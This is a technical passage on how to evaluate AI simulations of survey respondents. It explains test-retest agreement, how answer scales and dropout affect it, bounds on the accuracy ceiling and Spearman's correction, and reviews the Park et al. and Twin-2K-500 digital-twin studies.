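In Park and colleagues' design, participants answered the first questionnaire after a long interview but did not repeat the interview before the second. If the interview brought to mind considerations that were absent two weeks later, it may have lowered retest agreement a little, but the design gives no way to check this.

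### How the answer scale changes the figure

The number of options affects retest agreement so much that figures from different questionnaires are hard to compare. Park and colleagues scored 150 GSS questions, and their participants repeated 79.5% of their answers overall. They repeated 72.3% on the 80 questions with ordered options (such as degrees of agreement), 86.0% on the 18 with several unordered options, and 88.4% on the 52 yes/no questions. If the survey had included only the yes/no questions, the same people's retest agreement would have been about nine percentage points higher.

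The subject of a question matters as well as its format, since people repeated their answers to the unordered questions almost as often as to the yes/no ones, despite having more options to choose from. They repeated their answers to personality questions on a five-point scale less often than to any of these, at 57%. Yet when Park and colleagues averaged each person's answers into five trait scores, the scores from the two rounds correlated at 0.86. Most of the changes were evidently too small, or too random in direction, to alter anyone's trait scores much.

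A researcher can isolate the effect of the answer scale by counting agreement in the same set of answers in different ways. The table below applies four rules to the seven-point ratings that Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong collected, for all six dilemmas together and for the least consistent (Gas) and most consistent (Transplant).

| What counts as agreement | All six | Gas | Transplant |
|---|---|---|---|
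| The same point on the scale | 51% | 44% | 70% |
| The same category: for, neither or against | about 75% | 65% | 88% |
| Anything except crossing the midpoint | 86% | 80% | 92% |
| Partial credit for near misses | 84% | 80% | 89% |

Every row uses the same people and the same answers. We calculated the percentages from the researchers' figures on how many ratings changed and by how much. The third rule is lenient because it counts a move between "should" and "neither" as agreement. Without the 11% of pairs in which someone moved onto or off the midpoint, agreement is about 84%.

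The last row follows a rule that Toubia and colleagues used for their repeated questions. A yes/no answer either matches the first answer or does not, but an answer on a longer scale earns credit for how close it is to the first. Moving one point on a seven-point scale loses a sixth of the credit, and only a move from one end to the other loses all of it. Toubia and colleagues report a retest accuracy of 81.72%, which they describe as in line with earlier results such as those of Park and colleagues. But Park and colleagues gave no credit for near misses on the GSS, so the similarity of the two numbers is weak evidence that the two groups were equally consistent.

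Partial credit also raises the score expected from guessing. If two answers are independent and equally likely to fall on any of the seven points, they match exactly 14% of the time but earn 62% on average under Toubia and colleagues' rule. These figures are calculated from a simple model, and real answers are not spread so evenly.

Longer answer scales can be more reliable even though people repeat their exact answers less often on them. Alwin and Krosnick, in *The Reliability of Survey Attitude Measurement*, estimated the reliability of 96 attitude questions from five national surveys with three rounds each, and found that questions with more options tended to be more reliable. A longer scale records finer differences between people, which helps reliability, but it also gives each person more chances to answer one point away from her earlier choice, which lowers exact agreement.

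It makes sense to score the retest on the scale the developer will use for the verdicts. If the developer only wants to know whether panelists accept or reject a reply, small changes in the strength of their approval don't matter, and it can ask for two or three categories or recode a longer scale into them. It should choose the categories before seeing the results and score the simulator on them too, because a simulator that has to match seven-point ratings will look poor beside a retest that counts only reversals.

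### Who comes back

Retest agreement describes only the people who answer twice. Park and colleagues' recruitment firm invited back the 1,458 people it had recorded as finishing the first round, and 1,052 of them, or 72%, completed the second. In Toubia and colleagues' study, 2,058 of the original 2,509 participants, or 82%, completed all four rounds. The researchers had promised a $10 bonus for doing so and checked that participants understood the offer. The bonus may have helped, though the studies differed in many other ways.

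The people who dropped out of Park and colleagues' study differed little in background from those who stayed. They were somewhat older, and more often male, Republican and on low incomes. They also seem to have paid less attention. On twelve questions that tested whether participants understood the payoffs in a set of economic games, they gave the most common answer 7.4 times on average, compared with 8.5 for those who returned. The simulator also predicted their first-round answers less accurately, by about four percentage points.

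Nobody knows how consistent the missing people would have been. If their retest agreement had also been four points lower, agreement for all 1,458 would have been about 78.4% instead of 79.5%. This correction is small, but it rests on a guess, and a panel that loses half its members could need a much larger one. However many people drop out, the team should calculate the simulator's accuracy and retest agreement from the same people. Otherwise it would be judging predictions for the whole panel against the consistency of the more diligent members who returned.

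A retest needs an attention check in each round. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong recruited 461 people and excluded 67 who failed a check in the first round. Of the 356 who came back, 68 (nearly a fifth) failed the second check, which left 288. A single check at the start would have missed those 68, and their careless second answers would have made the panel look less consistent.

### How many people and questions, and what it costs

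A useful estimate of how many people reverse their answer to a single question takes a few hundred participants. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong calculated that they needed at least 282 people for a 95% confidence interval no more than ten percentage points wide if a fifth of participants reversed their judgment of a dilemma. They recruited many more to allow for dropout and failed checks. On the Gas dilemma, 20% reversed their judgment, with an interval from 16% to 26%.

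Estimating average agreement over many questions takes fewer people than estimating agreement on a single question. Park and colleagues found that retest agreement on the GSS averaged 79.6% in a random subset of 100 participants, with a standard deviation between people of about 10 points. If participants are independent and the questions are fixed, the margin of error for the average is about two points with 100 people and about one point with 400.

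Retest agreement is much less certain for one panelist than for the average. Suppose she has an 80% chance of repeating each answer, independently of the others. With 150 questions, the margin of error on her retest agreement is about six points either way. With 20, the most that any participant saw in OpenAI's study of chatbot replies, it is about 18 points. A panelist who repeated 16 of 20 verdicts could easily have a long-run repeat rate of two thirds, or of more than nine tenths. These margins, like those for the average, are derived from the stated assumptions and are not published results.

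Adding people cannot make up for having too few questions if the aim is to learn about questions not yet asked. Reversal rates differed widely between the six dilemmas. If we treat the six as a random sample of possible dilemmas, the average reversal rate has a margin of error of nearly five points either way, however many people answer. With 24 dilemmas that varied as much, the margin would be about two points.

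The second round costs little compared with a long interview. Park and colleagues paid each person who returned $30, half the first-round payment, for 258 answers, or about 12 cents an answer before recruitment fees and a bonus of up to $10. Toubia and colleagues paid $6 for a round that repeated 88 questions, or about 7 cents a question, not counting the bonus for completing the whole study.

A company can retest a random sample of its panel. At Park and colleagues' rate, asking 300 panelists to repeat 100 questions would cost about $3,500 and estimate average retest agreement on those questions to within a little over one point, if people differ as much as they did on the GSS. A third round would cost about the same again and would be worth paying for mainly when the gap between rounds is long or the subject is in the news, because people are then more likely to have really changed their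 minds.

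## Deriving a ceiling from retest agreement

Park and colleagues' participants repeated 79.5% of their answers after two weeks. Under fairly simple assumptions, the ceiling on the accuracy of predicting their answers lies between 79.5% and 89.2%, so a simulator could in principle match people's answers more often than they repeat them. Except where a source is named, the results below follow from a probability model and are not published findings.

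### Fresh draws from fixed probabilities

Suppose, as before, that each answer is an independent draw from a person's answer probabilities, and that those probabilities stay the same between the two rounds.

Government statisticians have used versions of this model since the 1960s to describe the disagreement between interviews and repeat interviews. Biemer reviews this work in *Simple Response Variance*. Jenke and King apply the model to yes/no questions, where someone who says yes with probability p gives two different answers when asked twice with probability 2p(1 − p). Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, describe the same behaviour by assuming that each respondent has a fixed preference between two options but sometimes reports the wrong one, with a probability below one half.

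If the person's chances of picking the options are p₁, p₂ and so on, she gives the first option twice with probability p₁², the second option twice with probability p₂², and so on. Her retest agreement is the sum of these:

a = p₁² + p₂² + … = Σp².

The best predictor always names her most likely answer and is right with probability

m = the largest of p₁, p₂, …

For example, a rater who prefers reply A to reply B 75% of the time has a retest agreement of 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5%, but always predicting A would be correct 75% of the time.

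A simulator that imitated her perfectly, choosing A at random 75% of the time, would match her answers only 62.5% of the time, which is her retest agreement. Jenke and King make the same comparison for someone who has a 70% chance of being better served by one of two options. Always choosing that option is right 70% of the time, while choosing it at random 70% of the time is right only 58% of the time. Retest agreement is therefore the score of a perfect copy, and a good forecaster can score higher.

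### Bounds on the ceiling

Two short steps connect a and m for any number of options. Since no option has a probability above m, replacing one factor in each square by m can only make the sum larger:

a = Σp² ≤ m × Σp = m,

because the probabilities add up to 1. For the other direction, m² is itself one of the squares in the sum, so m² ≤ a, and therefore m ≤ √a. Together,

a ≤ m ≤ √a.

The same bounds hold for averages over many people and questions. Write A for average retest agreement and M for the average of the best possible scores, which is the ceiling. If a ≤ m in every case, then A ≤ M. For the upper bound, the square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares, so M² is at most the average of m², which is at most A. Hence

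A ≤ M ≤ √A.

With A = 0.795, the ceiling is at least 79.5% and at most √0.795, or 89.2%. Using the separate retest figures for ordered, unordered and yes/no questions lowers the upper limit only to 89.0%.

A simulator that reached the ceiling would have a normalized accuracy between 1.00 and 1.12, so scores above 1.0 are possible, and they do occur on single questions. Park and colleagues' first simulated panelists, built with OpenAI's GPT-4o, matched 83% of participants' answers about whether they had a supervisor at work. That is about 1.05 times the rate at which participants repeated their own answers. Chance may have helped, since this is one of the highest ratios among well over a hundred questions. But a retest agreement of about 79% allows a ceiling of up to 89%, so a simulator could match 83% without luck.

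### Two panels with the same retest agreement

The range is wide because retest agreement is an average, and very different panels can have the same average. This is clearest with yes/no questions, where two such panels could each repeat 79.5% of their answers.

In the first panel, the coin-flip panel, 59% of people always give the same answer and 41% flip a coin each time, as in Converse's account. The coin flippers repeat themselves half the time, so retest agreement is 0.59 + 0.41/2 = 79.5%. A perfect predictor is always right about the people with fixed answers and right half the time about the coin flippers, so the ceiling is also 79.5%.

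In the other panel, everyone leans one way or the other and everyone is equally noisy. This is a simple version of the account given by Achen. Each person gives her usual answer with probability m and the opposite answer with probability 1 − m, so a = m² + (1 − m)². Solving for m gives

m = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2.

For a = 0.795 this is (1 + √0.59)/2, or 88.4%. Call this the equal-noise panel.

For yes/no questions, every panel's ceiling lies between these two extremes, and the coin-flip panel has the lowest possible ceiling. The equal-noise panel has the highest because the curve relating m to a bends downwards, so spreading the same average agreement unevenly across people lowers the average of m. Questions with more options raise the upper limit slightly, towards 89.2%.

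The same formula gives a range for the ceiling on any set of yes/no questions. Park and colleagues' 52 yes/no questions had a retest agreement of 88.4%, so the ceiling for those questions lies between 88.4% and 93.8%. The match between 88.4% and the equal-noise ceiling above is a coincidence. Clayton and colleagues had people choose between two invented candidates, then showed them the same pair again moments later. People picked the same candidate only about 75% of the time, which implies a ceiling between 75% and 85.4%.

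The difference between the two panels matters to anyone deciding whether to improve a simulator. A simulator that matches 79.5% of the answers has a normalized accuracy of 1.0 on either panel. On the coin-flip panel, it has reached the ceiling, and a longer interview would waste money. On the equal-noise panel, it is nine points below the ceiling, and some of those points may be recoverable.

Real panels probably fall between the extremes. In the larger kidney study, people matched their own usual choice on contested pairs 86% to 88% of the time, and their retest agreement was around 80%. With ten answers each, a coin-flip panel with 80% agreement would have matched its usual choices about 85% of the time, which is above its true ceiling of 80% because even a person flipping a coin ten times will usually get more of one side than the other. An equal-noise panel would have matched about 89%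 of the time. The participants fell between these figures, but the 80% estimate is too rough to place them more precisely.

### Why telling them apart takes four rounds

A third round seems the natural way to find out which kind of panel a company has. For yes/no questions, though, it adds nothing to the agreement rates. Three yes/no answers are either all alike or split two to one. If they are split, exactly one of the three possible pairs matches. So if T is the share of people whose three answers are all alike, average agreement between pairs of rounds is

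a = T + (1 − T)/3, which gives T = (3a − 1)/2.

For a = 0.795, T is 69.25% for any panel. In the coin-flip panel, the people with fixed answers contribute 59% and a quarter of the coin flippers contribute the rest. In the equal-noise panel, everyone has a 69.25% chance of giving three matching answers.

Three rounds do add some information when most people give the same answer. Suppose 80% of answers to a question are yes. In the coin-flip panel, "yes, yes, no" in any order is as common as "no, no, yes", because only the coin flippers change their answers. In the equal-noise panel, mixed sets of answers contain two yeses more often than two noes, since most people lean towards yes. But this test works only if people without an opinion favour neither side. If they tend to say yes, their mixed answers will lean the same way as those of an equal-noise panel.

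This limit has affected the debate between Converse's account and the measurement-error account. *Measuring Issue Preferences* says that neither had been rejected or well supported, partly because researchers relied on three-round surveys, which contain too little information to assess how well the models fit. Converse's nearly perfect fit on one question came from three rounds, so it did not rule out the alternative.

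The two panels first differ at four rounds. A person who says yes with probability p gives four matching answers with probability p⁴ + (1 − p)⁴. The table shows what a researcher would see in each panel when retest agreement is 79.5% in both.

| Answers over four rounds | Coin-flip panel | Equal-noise panel |
|---|---|---|
| All four alike | 64.1% | 61.1% |
| Three alike, one different | 20.5% | 32.6% |
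| Two of each | 15.4% | 6.3% |

The share of people with four matching answers differs between the panels by only three points, which is about the margin of error for a single question with 1,000 people. Even splits are much more informative, because a person answering by coin flip gives two yeses and two noes 37.5% of the time, while someone with a firm leaning seldom does. The panels differ by nine points in their share of even splits, and with 200 people the margin of error on the 15.4% is about five points. Averaging over many questions would reduce the number of people needed.

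A fourth round also narrows the range for the ceiling when the panel matches neither extreme. Suppose retest agreement is 79.5% and a tenth of the people split their four answers evenly. The ceiling then lies between 83.9% and 87.1%, a range about a third as wide as before. It is lowest if 22% of people answer at random and the rest give their usual answer about 93.5% of the time. It is highest if 37% always give the same answer and the rest give their usual answer about 80% of the time.

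The psychologist F. M. Lord studied the general problem in the 1960s, asking how to estimate the spread of ability in a population when each person had answered only a few test questions. *Learning Populations of Parameters* (2017) explains why more answers per person help. With t yes/no answers from each person, a researcher can estimate the population averages of p, p² and so on up to pᵗ, but not the averages of higher powers directly. This principle underlies the four-round test, in which the average of p⁴ separates the two panels.

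Recruiting more people cannot make up for having few rounds. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters*, Vinayak, Kong and colleagues (2019) measure error as the average distance people's estimated probabilities would have to move to reproduce the true spread. With t rounds, no method can guarantee an expected error below 1/(4t), however many people take part. On a scale from 0 to 1, this limit is 0.125 for two rounds and about 0.06 for four. When there are many people and few rounds, maximum likelihood estimation comes within a constant factor of the limit.

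Only part of a company's panel needs to go through all four rounds. The company could retest everyone, or a random sample, once and then ask a smaller group two more times. The main risk is that people will remember questions they have already answered three times.

### The ceiling for correlations

The ceiling also depends on how researchers score the predictions. Recommender systems, which suggest films or products, have a similar ceiling because users rate the same item differently on different days. Designers of these systems call it the "magic barrier", and *The Magic Barrier Revisited* (Jasberg and Sizov, 2017) develops a probabilistic model of it for several measures of accuracy.

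For correlations, the ceiling has an exact formula. Suppose each recorded answer is the sum of a lasting attitude and noise that is unrelated to the attitude and new in each round. If attitudes stay the same between two rounds, the correlation between the rounds equals the reliability, R, which is the share of variation in answers that comes from attitudes.

If a model predicts every lasting attitude exactly, only the recorded answers contain noise. The correlation between the predictions and the answers is then the standard deviation of the attitudes divided by the standard deviation of the answers, which equals √R. If the retest correlation R is 0.76, a perfect predictor correlates with people's answers at √0.76, or about 0.87.

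Dividing a simulator's correlation by the retest correlation therefore corrects too much. The perfect predictor would get 0.87/0.76 = 1.15, although a correlation cannot be above 1. The right divisor for the noise in people's answers is the square root of their reliability. If the simulator's answers also vary from one run to the next, a researcher can remove that noise in the same way. The result is Spearman's correction:

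corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(people's reliability × simulator's reliability).

Park and colleagues apply this correction to simulated panelists that ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and received both a person's interview and their other survey answers. They use latent correlations, as in their comparison with the three-round surveys. On questions with ordered options, the simulated and real answers correlated at 0.64, people's retest correlation was 0.76, and two runs of the simulator correlated at 0.98. The formula gives 0.64/√(0.76 × 0.98) = 0.74, the figure they report.

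| Type of question | Observed correlation | People's retest correlation | Observed divided by retest | Spearman's correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered options (76 questions) | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Yes/no (32 questions) | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.82 |

(The fourth column is calculated from the two before it.)

The choice of divisor changes how much the simulator appears to miss. On the ordered questions, dividing by retest agreement gives 0.84, which seems fairly close to perfect, while Spearman's correction gives 0.74. Squaring 0.74 shows that the simulator's answers account for about 55% of the lasting differences between people, and noise in people's answers cannot explain the rest.

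The contrast is larger for personality. Park and colleagues compared each person's profile of five trait scores with the simulated profile and found an average correlation of 0.86. Their preregistered normalization, which divides by people's own consistency, raises this to 1.00, while Spearman's correction raises it to only 0.88. Part of the gap probably comes from how they averaged the ratios, because dividing 0.86 by the average retest correlation of 0.95 gives only 0.91. Still, only the preregistered method implies that the simulator's predictions of these profiles cannot be improved. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) also corrects for reliability when it compares people's trait scores with those of their simulations.

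Researchers should consider whether to correct for the simulator's noise as well as the person's. GPT-4o gave the same answer in two runs only 79% of the time, while Claude Opus 5.5 did so at least 95% of the time. Opus was also 3.5 to 4.5 percentage points more accurate for every kind of simulated panelist. But after correcting for both kinds of noise, Park and colleagues found the two models indistinguishable on the General Social Survey, because GPT-4o received a larger correction for its own inconsistency. Correcting for both is a fair way to compare what the models can infer about people. A developer who will run the simulator once per question should correct only for the panelist's noise, because the simulator's noise will still affect the results.

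Unlike accuracy, correlation has the same ceiling in the coin-flip and equal-noise panels, provided the predictor can give graded answers, such as a 50% chance of yes for someone who flips coins. With yes and no equally common overall, reliability in both panels is 0.59, so a perfect predictor reaches a correlation of √0.59, or 0.77. The uncertainty about the ceiling comes from forcing the predictor to name a single answer, so scoring probability forecasts also removes it. But correlations ignore constant errors, so a simulator that rated every chatbot reply one point too high could still have a perfect correlation.

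### When the assumptions fail

Jenke and King give three conditions for measuring inconsistency properly with repeated questions. People must not remember the first round, nothing relevant may change between rounds, and dropping out must be unrelated to how consistent a person is. If people remember their first answers, retest agreement rises and the ceiling comes out too high, while relevant changes between rounds lower agreement and make the ceiling too low.

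If people remember their first answers, retest agreement is too high, and the ceiling may be lower than that agreement suggests. Suppose participants recalled and repeated a fifth of their answers and gave fresh ones to the other questions. If measured agreement were 79.5%, agreement among the fresh answers would be only 74.4%, and the ceiling would lie between 74.4% and 86.2%. So even the lower bound of 79.5% holds only if people had forgotten their first answers. The one-fifth figure is invented, but Park and colleagues' comparison with the three-round surveys suggests that memory may have played some part in their retest.

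Real changes of mind have the opposite effect. If a person's answer probabilities are p in the first round and q in the second, her chance of repeating her answer is Σpq, which is still at most m, her highest probability in the first round. The lower bound on the ceiling therefore still holds, but the upper bound can fail. For example, if panelists are always certain of their answers but change their minds about a tenth of the questions between rounds, retest agreement is 90%. That would put the ceiling at no more than 94.9%, but a predictor given their first-round views would get every first-round answer right.

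Two rounds are not enough to measure how often this happens, but Zaller and Feldman report that surveys with three and five rounds suggest almost all of the inconsistency is random. Hill (2001) tests this more directly in *An Extension and Test of Converse's "Black-and-White" Model of Response Stability*, adding a group that changes its opinions for rational reasons to Converse's two groups and estimating the size of each. Over two weeks, real change is probably rare enough that the upper bound remains roughly right, except on subjects in the news.

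The model can also fail because a person's answers on the same day share some of their noise. Suppose a panelist is strict on half of all days and lenient on the other half. She accepts a borderline chatbot reply 30% of the time on strict days and 90% of the time on lenient days, or 60% overall. A predictor given only her overall probability is right 60% of the time. One that is also given her mood is right 80% of the time, because it can predict "unacceptable" on strict days and "acceptable" on lenient days. A simulator might detect her mood if its input includes her answers to other questions from the same day.

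Her retest agreement also depends on her mood. If the company asks again two weeks later, when her mood is equally likely to be strict or lenient, she repeats her verdict 52% of the time. If it asks a few minutes later, while her mood is the same, she repeats it 70% of the time. The two figures lead to different ceilings. The longer gap suits a simulator that knows only her lasting views, and the shorter gap suits one that also has information about that day.

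## Normalized accuracy in the large simulation studies

The best-known result in this field, the 85% that Park and colleagues reported in November 2024, is the simulated panelists' accuracy divided by the participants' own consistency. The simulated panelists matched 68.85% of participants' answers to the General Social Survey (GSS), and the participants repeated 81.25% of their own answers two weeks later. A reader who saw only the headline could easily mistake 85% for the share of answers that the simulator got right.

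A second large study reported a similar ratio, 88%, the following year. A larger team then gave new questions to the same people and their simulations, and the simulations were hardly more accurate than ones based only on each person's demographics. So a high ratio in one study does not guarantee useful predictions in another.

### What Park and colleagues measured

The interview followed a script that sociologists had written for the American Voices Project, a study of life in the United States. Park and colleagues chose an existing script so that they could not inadvertently fit the interview to the later tests. It starts with the person's life story, then turns to subjects such as work, health, money, religion and politics. A synthetic voice read out 99 scripted questions, and GPT-4o generated about 82 follow-up questions per interview.

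Participants then answered the core questions of the GSS and a 44-item questionnaire measuring the "Big Five" personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. They also played five economic games for real money. In one, each participant received $5 and decided how much to give to another participant. Finally, they took part in five experiments. These test whether simulations reproduce average differences between groups, so they provide little information about individuals.

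On the GSS, the researchers calculated normalized accuracy for each person, then averaged these ratios across participants. For the personality traits and the games, where the answers are numbers, they used a ratio of correlations instead.

### How the headline changed

The main text of the study's 2026 revision gives raw accuracy beside retest agreement, "for clearer understanding", instead of leading with the ratio as before. The normalized figures, which the researchers had promised in their preregistration, now appear in brackets in a supplementary table.

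The revision also scores fewer questions. The original paper used 177 GSS questions, but the interview had asked some of them almost word for word, such as whether the person was born in the United States. A simulator could find those answers in the transcript without inferring anything. Park and colleagues compared every GSS question with every interview question and dropped 27 from the scoring. They dropped the question about astrological sign, for example, because the interview had asked for a date of birth.

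This made the test harder. Simulated panelists built with Claude Opus 5.5 from the interviews matched 72.4% of answers on all 177 questions, but 69.4% on the remaining 150. Retest agreement also fell, from 81.25% to 79.5%, because the removed questions included facts, such as where people were born, that they report very consistently. The original GPT-4o simulations have a normalized accuracy of 0.83 on the shorter list, compared with the published 0.85.

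The table shows both models' results on the 150 questions for five kinds of information about the person. The demographic facts are age, gender, race, political ideology and party.

| Information given to the model | GPT-4o, raw | GPT-4o, normalized | Opus 5.5, raw | Opus 5.5, normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five demographic facts | 56.2% | 0.71 | 60.4% | 0.77 |
| A short self-description | 56.2% | 0.71 | 59.7% | 0.76 |
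| Interview | 65.6% | 0.83 | 69.4% | 0.88 |
| Other survey answers | 64.9% | 0.82 | 69.3% | 0.88 |
| Interview and survey answers | 68.3% | 0.86 | 72.8% | 0.92 |
| Participants' own retest | 79.5% | | 79.5% | |

With the best inputs, Opus 5.5 comes within seven percentage points of retest agreement. But under the probability model in the previous section, the highest possible accuracy could be anywhere from 79.5% to 89.2%. Opus 5.5's raw accuracy of 72.8% is therefore between 82% and 92% of that maximum, and the normalized figure corresponds to the upper end of this range.

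The 0.92 is also partly due to timing, because the survey answers in the model's input came from the same round as the answers it had to predict. When Park and colleagues scored the same predictions against participants' second-round answers, accuracy fell from 72.8% to 70.7% for the simulation with both kinds of input and from 69.4% to 68.5% for the interview simulation. It barely changed for the demographic simulation. Some participants may have changed their minds between rounds. A mood or train of thought may also have affected many of a person's first-round answers at once, as with the panelist who is strict on some days and lenient on others.

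The second-round score is fairer to compare with the retest, because both measure how well information from one round predicts answers in another. Dividing 70.7 by 79.5 gives a normalized accuracy of 0.89.

### Interviews against surveys

The original paper concluded that interviews gave a model more information about people than surveys did. With GPT-4o, simulations built from survey answers had a normalized accuracy of 0.76 on the GSS, compared with 0.85 for those built from interviews. In the revision, both kinds of simulation scored 0.88 with Opus 5.5.

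The two versions gave the model different survey answers. In the original comparison, which covered 100 participants, Park and colleagues removed every answer in the same category as the question being predicted. In the revision, they removed only the answer to that question. A model predicting whether someone thinks sex before marriage is wrong could therefore use the same person's answer about sex between teenagers. Survey answers can evidently predict a new answer as well as a two-hour interview can, if the questions are similar enough.

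The interview keeps most of its value when the model receives much less of it. With a random 80% of each transcript removed, Opus 5.5 still matched 67.1% of answers. With a bullet-point summary of the interview, it matched 68.7%, so most of the useful information lay in what people said rather than how they said it.

The average over 150 questions hides a difference that matters for anyone who wants to simulate a panel on questions of value:

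| Type of question | Demographic facts | Interview | Interview and survey answers | Retest | Last two columns as a ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political attitudes and votes (67) | 62% | 67% | 71% | 78% | 0.91 |
| Social and moral attitudes (30) | 61% | 65% | 69% | 79% | 0.87 |
| Self-descriptions (18) | 45% | 66% | 68% | 76% | 0.89 |
| Facts and behaviors (35) | 65% | 80% | 81% | 85% | 0.95 |

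(All simulations use Opus 5.5. The ratio divides the averages shown, not each person's scores.)

The interview raised accuracy by 15 percentage points on facts and behaviors, but by only 4 on social and moral attitudes. Park and colleagues used Opus 5.5 to check the transcripts of 200 participants for answers to the GSS questions. Participants had stated or implied the answer for 70% of the items about facts and behaviors, but for only 24% of those about social and moral attitudes. People mention their jobs and families when they tell their life story, but they seldom mention their views on assisted suicide. Verdicts on chatbot replies are probably more like the attitudes than the facts.

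The simulations predicted choices in the economic games much less accurately than personality, where the simulation with both kinds of input had a perfect score after normalization. On the games, that simulation had a normalized correlation of 0.44, while the one given only five demographic facts scored 0.61. None of the simulations predicted people's choices more closely than guessing the sample average for everyone would have.

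Three of the researchers cofounded Simile, a company that develops simulations of human behavior, and a fourth holds equity in it. They state that they completed the design, data collection and first analyses before the company was founded, and made the revisions afterward. Other researchers can apply for access to participants' survey responses, but the interviews remain private, so outsiders cannot rebuild the simulations that relied on them.

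### Models trained on other people's answers

If other panelists have already answered a question, a developer can predict a new panelist's answer without a language model. Park and colleagues tested this with gradient-boosted decision trees, a standard statistical method that combines many small if-then rules. They trained a separate model for each of the 150 questions, using about 840 other participants' answers to that question. Each model predicted a new person's answer from that person's other GSS answers, personality answers and five demographic facts.

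The trees matched 72.6% of answers, practically the same as Opus 5.5 with the interview and survey answers. Unlike Opus 5.5, they had the advantage of learning from other people's answers to the question they were predicting. When the researchers converted each interview transcript into a list of numbers and trained the trees on those numbers, accuracy was 61.6%, no better than the 62.1% that trees reached with demographic facts alone.

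The trees' accuracy depended on how many people had already answered:

| People whose answers trained the model | 25 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 400 | 841 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 57.6% | 60.9% | 66.9% | 69.8% | 71.2% | 72.6% |

Trained on 200 people's answers, the trees predicted about as well as Opus 5.5 did with a two-hour interview. A company that has long questionnaires from its whole panel could therefore ask 200 panelists a new question and predict the others' answers at little cost. For a question that nobody has answered yet, the company would still need a language model.

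Park and colleagues built the study's most accurate simulator from Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight language model. They gave it the same interviews and survey answers that Opus 5.5 received, and trained it on other participants' answers to the GSS, the personality questionnaire, the games and the experiments. It matched 75.2% of GSS answers, about 0.95 of retest agreement. It matched 69.0% without the training, and 62.2% with the training but only demographic facts about each person, so the interviews and survey answers contributed more than the training did.

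The trained model scored 2.5 percentage points higher than Opus 5.5 with the same information about each person, so at least that much of Opus 5.5's shortfall was avoidable simulator error rather than a result of panelists' inconsistency. We could not have learned this from a normalized accuracy of 0.92 alone. However, the model had to be trained on answers to the same questions, and Park and colleagues warn that such training can make a model worse at other tasks.

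### Twin-2K-500

The second large study, Twin-2K-500, differs from the first in almost every part of its design. Toubia and colleagues asked 2,058 Americans 500 questions over three rounds, with no interview. The questions covered demographics, personality, reasoning ability and economic preferences. They also included 16 classic experiments on biases in judgment and a pricing study, in which participants decided whether to buy each of 40 products at a randomly chosen price. A fourth round repeated these 17 tasks.

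The researchers created each digital twin by giving a language model a person's answers to all the questions outside the 17 tasks, then asking it to complete those tasks as that person. One task describes a flu that kills 10% of the people who catch it and a vaccine that kills 5%, then asks whether the participant would take the vaccine. Another tests whether people keep spending money on something just because they have already paid for it.

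The researchers scored the twins and the retest with the same partial-credit rule, under which accuracy is 1 minus the distance between two answers as a fraction of the answer scale. With GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, the twins scored 71.72%. People's own answers in the fourth round scored 81.72%, and Toubia and colleagues report the ratio of the two as 87.67%. Even random guessing scored 59.17%.

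Changing the method made little difference. Twelve versions, with different models, formats and instructions, all scored between 67.9% and 71.9%. Asking the model to reason before answering did not help, nor did training it on 500 examples. Replacing a person's full answers with a summary lowered the score to 68.0%.

Some results suggest that the scores were steady because the twins answered too much alike, rather than because they had come close to what the inputs allow. About 45% of participants refused the vaccine, compared with 4% of the twins. Participants were split between two lotteries, but every twin chose the safer one. When nearly all the twins give the same answer, their answers contain almost no information about how people differ, whatever the average accuracy.

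### The same twins on new questions

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) compared the twins with simpler simulations, which made it clearer whether the twins' accuracy depended on knowledge of the individual. The team, which included most of the Twin-2K-500 researchers, invited the same participants to 19 new studies, and 1,784 took part. The studies had 164 preregistered outcomes and covered subjects such as privacy, politics, hiring algorithms and the sharing of misinformation. Many of the questions were new, so they were less likely than the classic experiments to have been in the model's training data.

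Peng and colleagues compared the full twins with a model given only 14 demographic facts about each person and with a model given the same prompt for everyone, containing no personal information. Accuracy follows the same partial-credit rule as before, and the correlation measures how well the simulations rank people on each outcome.

| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
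|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| None (random guessing) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Adding hundreds of answers about a person raised accuracy by 0.002 over demographics, which was not statistically significant, and by 0.014 over no personal information. Full twins did better on the correlation, which was positive for 157 of the 164 outcomes, so the extra answers did help the model tell people apart. But the correlation was only 0.197, which Peng and colleagues compare to the correlation between height and intelligence.

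People's inconsistency cannot explain such a low correlation. Even if the answers to these questions were very noisy, with a retest correlation of only 0.5, a perfect predictor would still reach √0.5, or about 0.71, by the formula in the previous section.

Peng and colleagues did not divide their main measures by retest accuracy, but doing so would have made these results look good. If the new questions had the same retest accuracy as the original 17 tasks (81.72%), normalized accuracy would be 92% for the full twins, 91% for the demographic simulations, and 90% for the model with no information about anyone. The last figure is higher than the 87.67% reported for the full twins in the original study.

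### Newer models and the same dataset

The original twins ran on GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025, but other models were no real improvement on its 71.72% accuracy. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* repeated the 17 original tasks with six other models, including several from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and their accuracy ranged from 67.8% to 72.0%.

The study also calculated correlations across people for each question. Most were below 0.30, and for about half of the tasks they were no higher than random answers could have produced. Correlations within each person, across the questions of a task, were much higher. So the models predicted which questions tend to get high answers much better than they predicted which people give them.

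All the models also made predictions that were too low for people who gave high answers and too high for people who gave low ones. Some of this would happen even with a perfect predictor of people's lasting attitudes, because an unusually high answer is partly due to chance on the day and tends to be above the person's lasting attitude. But the low correlations suggest that the models also gave different people answers that were too similar.

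Similar accuracy also did not mean similar behavior. Each model reproduced between 5 and 11 of the 16 classic effects in the experiments. DeepSeek V4-Flash reproduced 11 but was not among the two most accurate models, which reproduced 7 each. In a task where people bet repeatedly on uncertain outcomes, all the models picked the best strategy, but only about 30% of people did.

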